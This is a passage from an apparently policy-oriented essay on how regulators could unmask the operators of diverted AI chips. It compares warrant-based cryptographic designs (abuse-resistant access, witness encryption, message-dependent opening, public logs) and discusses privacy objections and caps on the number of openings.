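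The authority should therefore have the key holders count the openings for each operator, across all agencies and over at least a year, since no single requester sees them all. The key holders could check a name against the count before releasing it. If the same company came up for the fifth time in a year, a judge could review all five requests together. If inspections had confirmed the earlier suspicions, the judge should readily approve the new request. If the inspections had found nothing, the company's network may have a lasting fault, or the agency may be using weak flags to study the company.

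### Warrants that the system checks

All these rules depend on key holders who follow them. Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer, in *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (2021), tried to build the limits into the cryptography itself. They designed their system for encrypted messages, but it could treat a chip's encrypted identity as the message. Their design depends on three functions, which everyone can know in advance:

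- The global policy function, $p(w)$, equals 1 if the system permits the warrant $w$. It could reject any warrant that covers more than one chip.
- The scope check, $\theta(w, \text{meta})$, equals 1 if the warrant covers a report with particular metadata, such as its date and token.
- The transparency function, $t(w)$, determines what the public learns about the warrant.

An opening would go as follows:

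1. BIS writes a warrant for the operator's identity behind one token, valid for seven days.
2. A judge reads the evidence and approves or refuses the warrant.
3. BIS activates the warrant by publishing $t(w)$, for instance the agency's name and the type of violation, on a public ledger that nobody can edit. It adds a proof that $p(w) = 1$.
4. The identity in a report decrypts only if $\theta(w, \text{meta}) = 1$. All other reports stay closed.

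A judge who conspired with BIS could still approve a warrant without good evidence. But the two could not open anything without publishing, so outsiders would notice if the number of warrants jumped. Green and colleagues stress that "abuse resistant" does not mean impossible to abuse.

### Why past reports are harder to protect

This works well for reports that chips send after BIS activates the warrant. BIS posts an encrypted copy of the warrant to the ledger. Each chip downloads the latest copy and uses it to encrypt its identity, so that BIS recovers the identity if the warrant covers the report and otherwise learns nothing. The chip cannot read the warrant. Nobody holds a master key that could be stolen and used to open every report.

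In the running example, where diverted chips keep reporting, BIS would lose very little by waiting for future reports. It could get a warrant for a token with five flags and learn the operator's name from the next day's report, unless the month ended and the token changed before then. But if the smuggler switched the chip off after the fifth slow reply, BIS would never learn who had it. A treaty body could not examine last month's suspicious report either.

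Opening past reports is much harder because a chip encrypts its identity before the warrant exists. The encryption must prevent everyone from reading the identity at first, but allow it to be read under a warrant issued months later. The usual solution is to store a key that decrypts every report, but a thief or a corrupt official could then use the key without leaving a trace.

Green and colleagues replace the key with witness encryption, which locks a message to a statement, such as that a judge has approved a warrant covering this report and that the ledger has published it. Anyone who can prove the statement can decrypt the message. Cryptographers have candidate schemes for particular kinds of statement, but the strong form that the design requires is unlikely to exist for statements in general. The researchers also proved that any system meeting their definition for past messages would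 yield this kind of encryption for a related set of statements, so no other design that meets the definition can avoid the difficulty. They suggest that access to past messages may be inherently open to abuse.

If chip reports are stored for later opening, someone must therefore hold a key, at least for now. Splitting the key among several bodies makes misuse harder, but if enough of them collude, they can open reports without any ledger recording it. The authority could limit the damage by using a new key each month and destroying old ones after a year or so, though secret copies might survive.

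### Approving a type of report

Message-dependent opening, which Sakai, Emura and colleagues introduced in 2012, gives less protection but works on stored reports. It divides the power to open between two bodies. An opener holds the opening secret, and an "admitter" decides which messages the opener may use it on.

In outline, the chip hides its identity $I$ behind two random values and attaches

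$$C = I \cdot K_1 \cdot K_2.$$

It encrypts $K_1$ for the opener and $K_2$ under a public key computed from the report's text. Only the admitter can produce the matching private key. The admitter can therefore release a key for one text, which lets the opener open only reports with that text. Opening any report requires both parties, and if they cooperate they can open every report.

This approach suits firmware anomalies because the firmware measurement is part of what the chip signs. The admitter could release the key for one unapproved measurement, and chips running approved firmware would stay anonymous even if the opener tried to identify them. But the key works on every report with the same text, so if the regulator's list of approved firmware is missing a routine update, releasing one key could unmask thousands of compliant chips. The admitter should therefore check how many reports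 share the text before releasing the key.

This approach works less well for slow replies, because the chip signs before anyone knows how long its reply will take. The text could instead include the date and the chip's token, so that each approval covered one chip on one day. The admitter would then need to see the timing evidence separately, and its job would be much like a judge's.

### Public logs and bans on other uses

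A public log can make a bulk opening visible even if the cryptography does not prevent it. *Harm reduction for cryptographic backdoors* (Kleppmann, 2021) proposes such a log for intercepted messages, with a separate entry for each device. Anyone can read the country, the reason and the dates, but the device's identity is sealed. The messaging company may add fake entries to hide the exact number of targets, so the log may show more targets than there are but never fewer. An oversight board in each country sees every warrant, checks that it is genuine, and has the legal power to stop abuse.

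If a chip log had one entry for each report opened, an agency that opened a day's flags would have to post 10,890 entries, which would clearly stand out from a normal day. Kleppmann's log is reliable because a phone will not release its messages until it has checked the entry. With stored chip reports, the key holders would have to make that check, so the log would be only as reliable as they were.

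None of these systems controls what an agent does with a name. The law should let BIS use a name only for the violation cited in its request. It should also forbid agencies from merging names from separate cases into one database, because that would let them map a fleet of chips through narrow requests.

An opening made for a smuggling case may turn up evidence of something else, such as theft. Under US wiretap law, an officer who overhears an unrelated crime can generally testify about it only after a judge finds that the interception was lawful. A chip law could similarly let a judge approve using the name in another serious criminal case. It should never allow the name to be used for licensing decisions, trade negotiations or choosing targets for spying.

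Auditors would struggle to detect a quiet breach of these rules. They could compare BIS's licence processing times for operators it has unmasked and cleared with those for similar operators it has never unmasked. But the five-flag rule would wrongly unmask only about 140 chips a year, so this comparison would reveal only large differences.

### The privacy objection and the case against a strict cap

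Critics of government access to encrypted data have mostly argued that it would make everyone less secure. Monteiro (2026), in *Security Is Not Enough*, points out that this argument largely does not apply to systems like the one Green and colleagues designed, which aim to give access without that danger. Yet longtime critics also had objections beyond security to Apple's plan to scan photos. Monteiro concludes that privacy must involve more than security, but does not try to define what else it includes.

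One remaining objection to unmasking chips is that a government can change what counts as a violation, even if nobody ever steals a key. Apple's photo list drew a similar objection. This matters less to a company than to a person, because a company mostly wants to hide its fleet from rivals, which good security does. But it matters a great deal to a government whose chips a rival state can unmask.

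Monteiro's account of the Clipper chip suggests that buyers may share the concern. The opposition that defeated Clipper came largely from industry, although nobody ever found a flaw in the chip that exposed encrypted calls. Companies objected partly because they expected foreign customers to refuse a product that only the US government could unlock. A Malaysian cloud company might feel the same about a chip that only the US government could unmask.

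People who accept this objection will want very few openings, however secure each one is. The simplest way to limit them is a fixed cap, for example 50 a month. The global policy function could enforce the cap if every warrant had to carry a number from 1 to 50 and the ledger rejected repeats within the same month.

The main argument against a strict cap is that it would hide large smuggling rings. In the running example, 1,012 chips reach five flags in the first month, and opening them at 50 a month would take about 20 months, more than half of a chip's three useful years. The delay would hardly matter if one company had diverted them all, because the first opening would identify it and inspectors could count its remaining chips. But smugglers often buy through many small firms. If 200 shell companies had diverted five chips each, the first 50 openings would identify about 45 of them, and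 about 66 would still be unknown after four months. A smuggler who knew the cap could also use it up by slowing other companies' traffic until their chips were flagged.

A cap that rises only when the authority's earlier openings prove accurate would avoid much of this. The authority could open 50 reports, wait for inspectors to check the chips, and open 200 more only if nearly all the chips had been diverted. A third batch of about 760 would then cover the rest of the ring. If the authority had started with single flags instead, about 46 of the first 50 chips would be compliant, and it would have to stop there, long before it exposed all 9,990 compliant chips.
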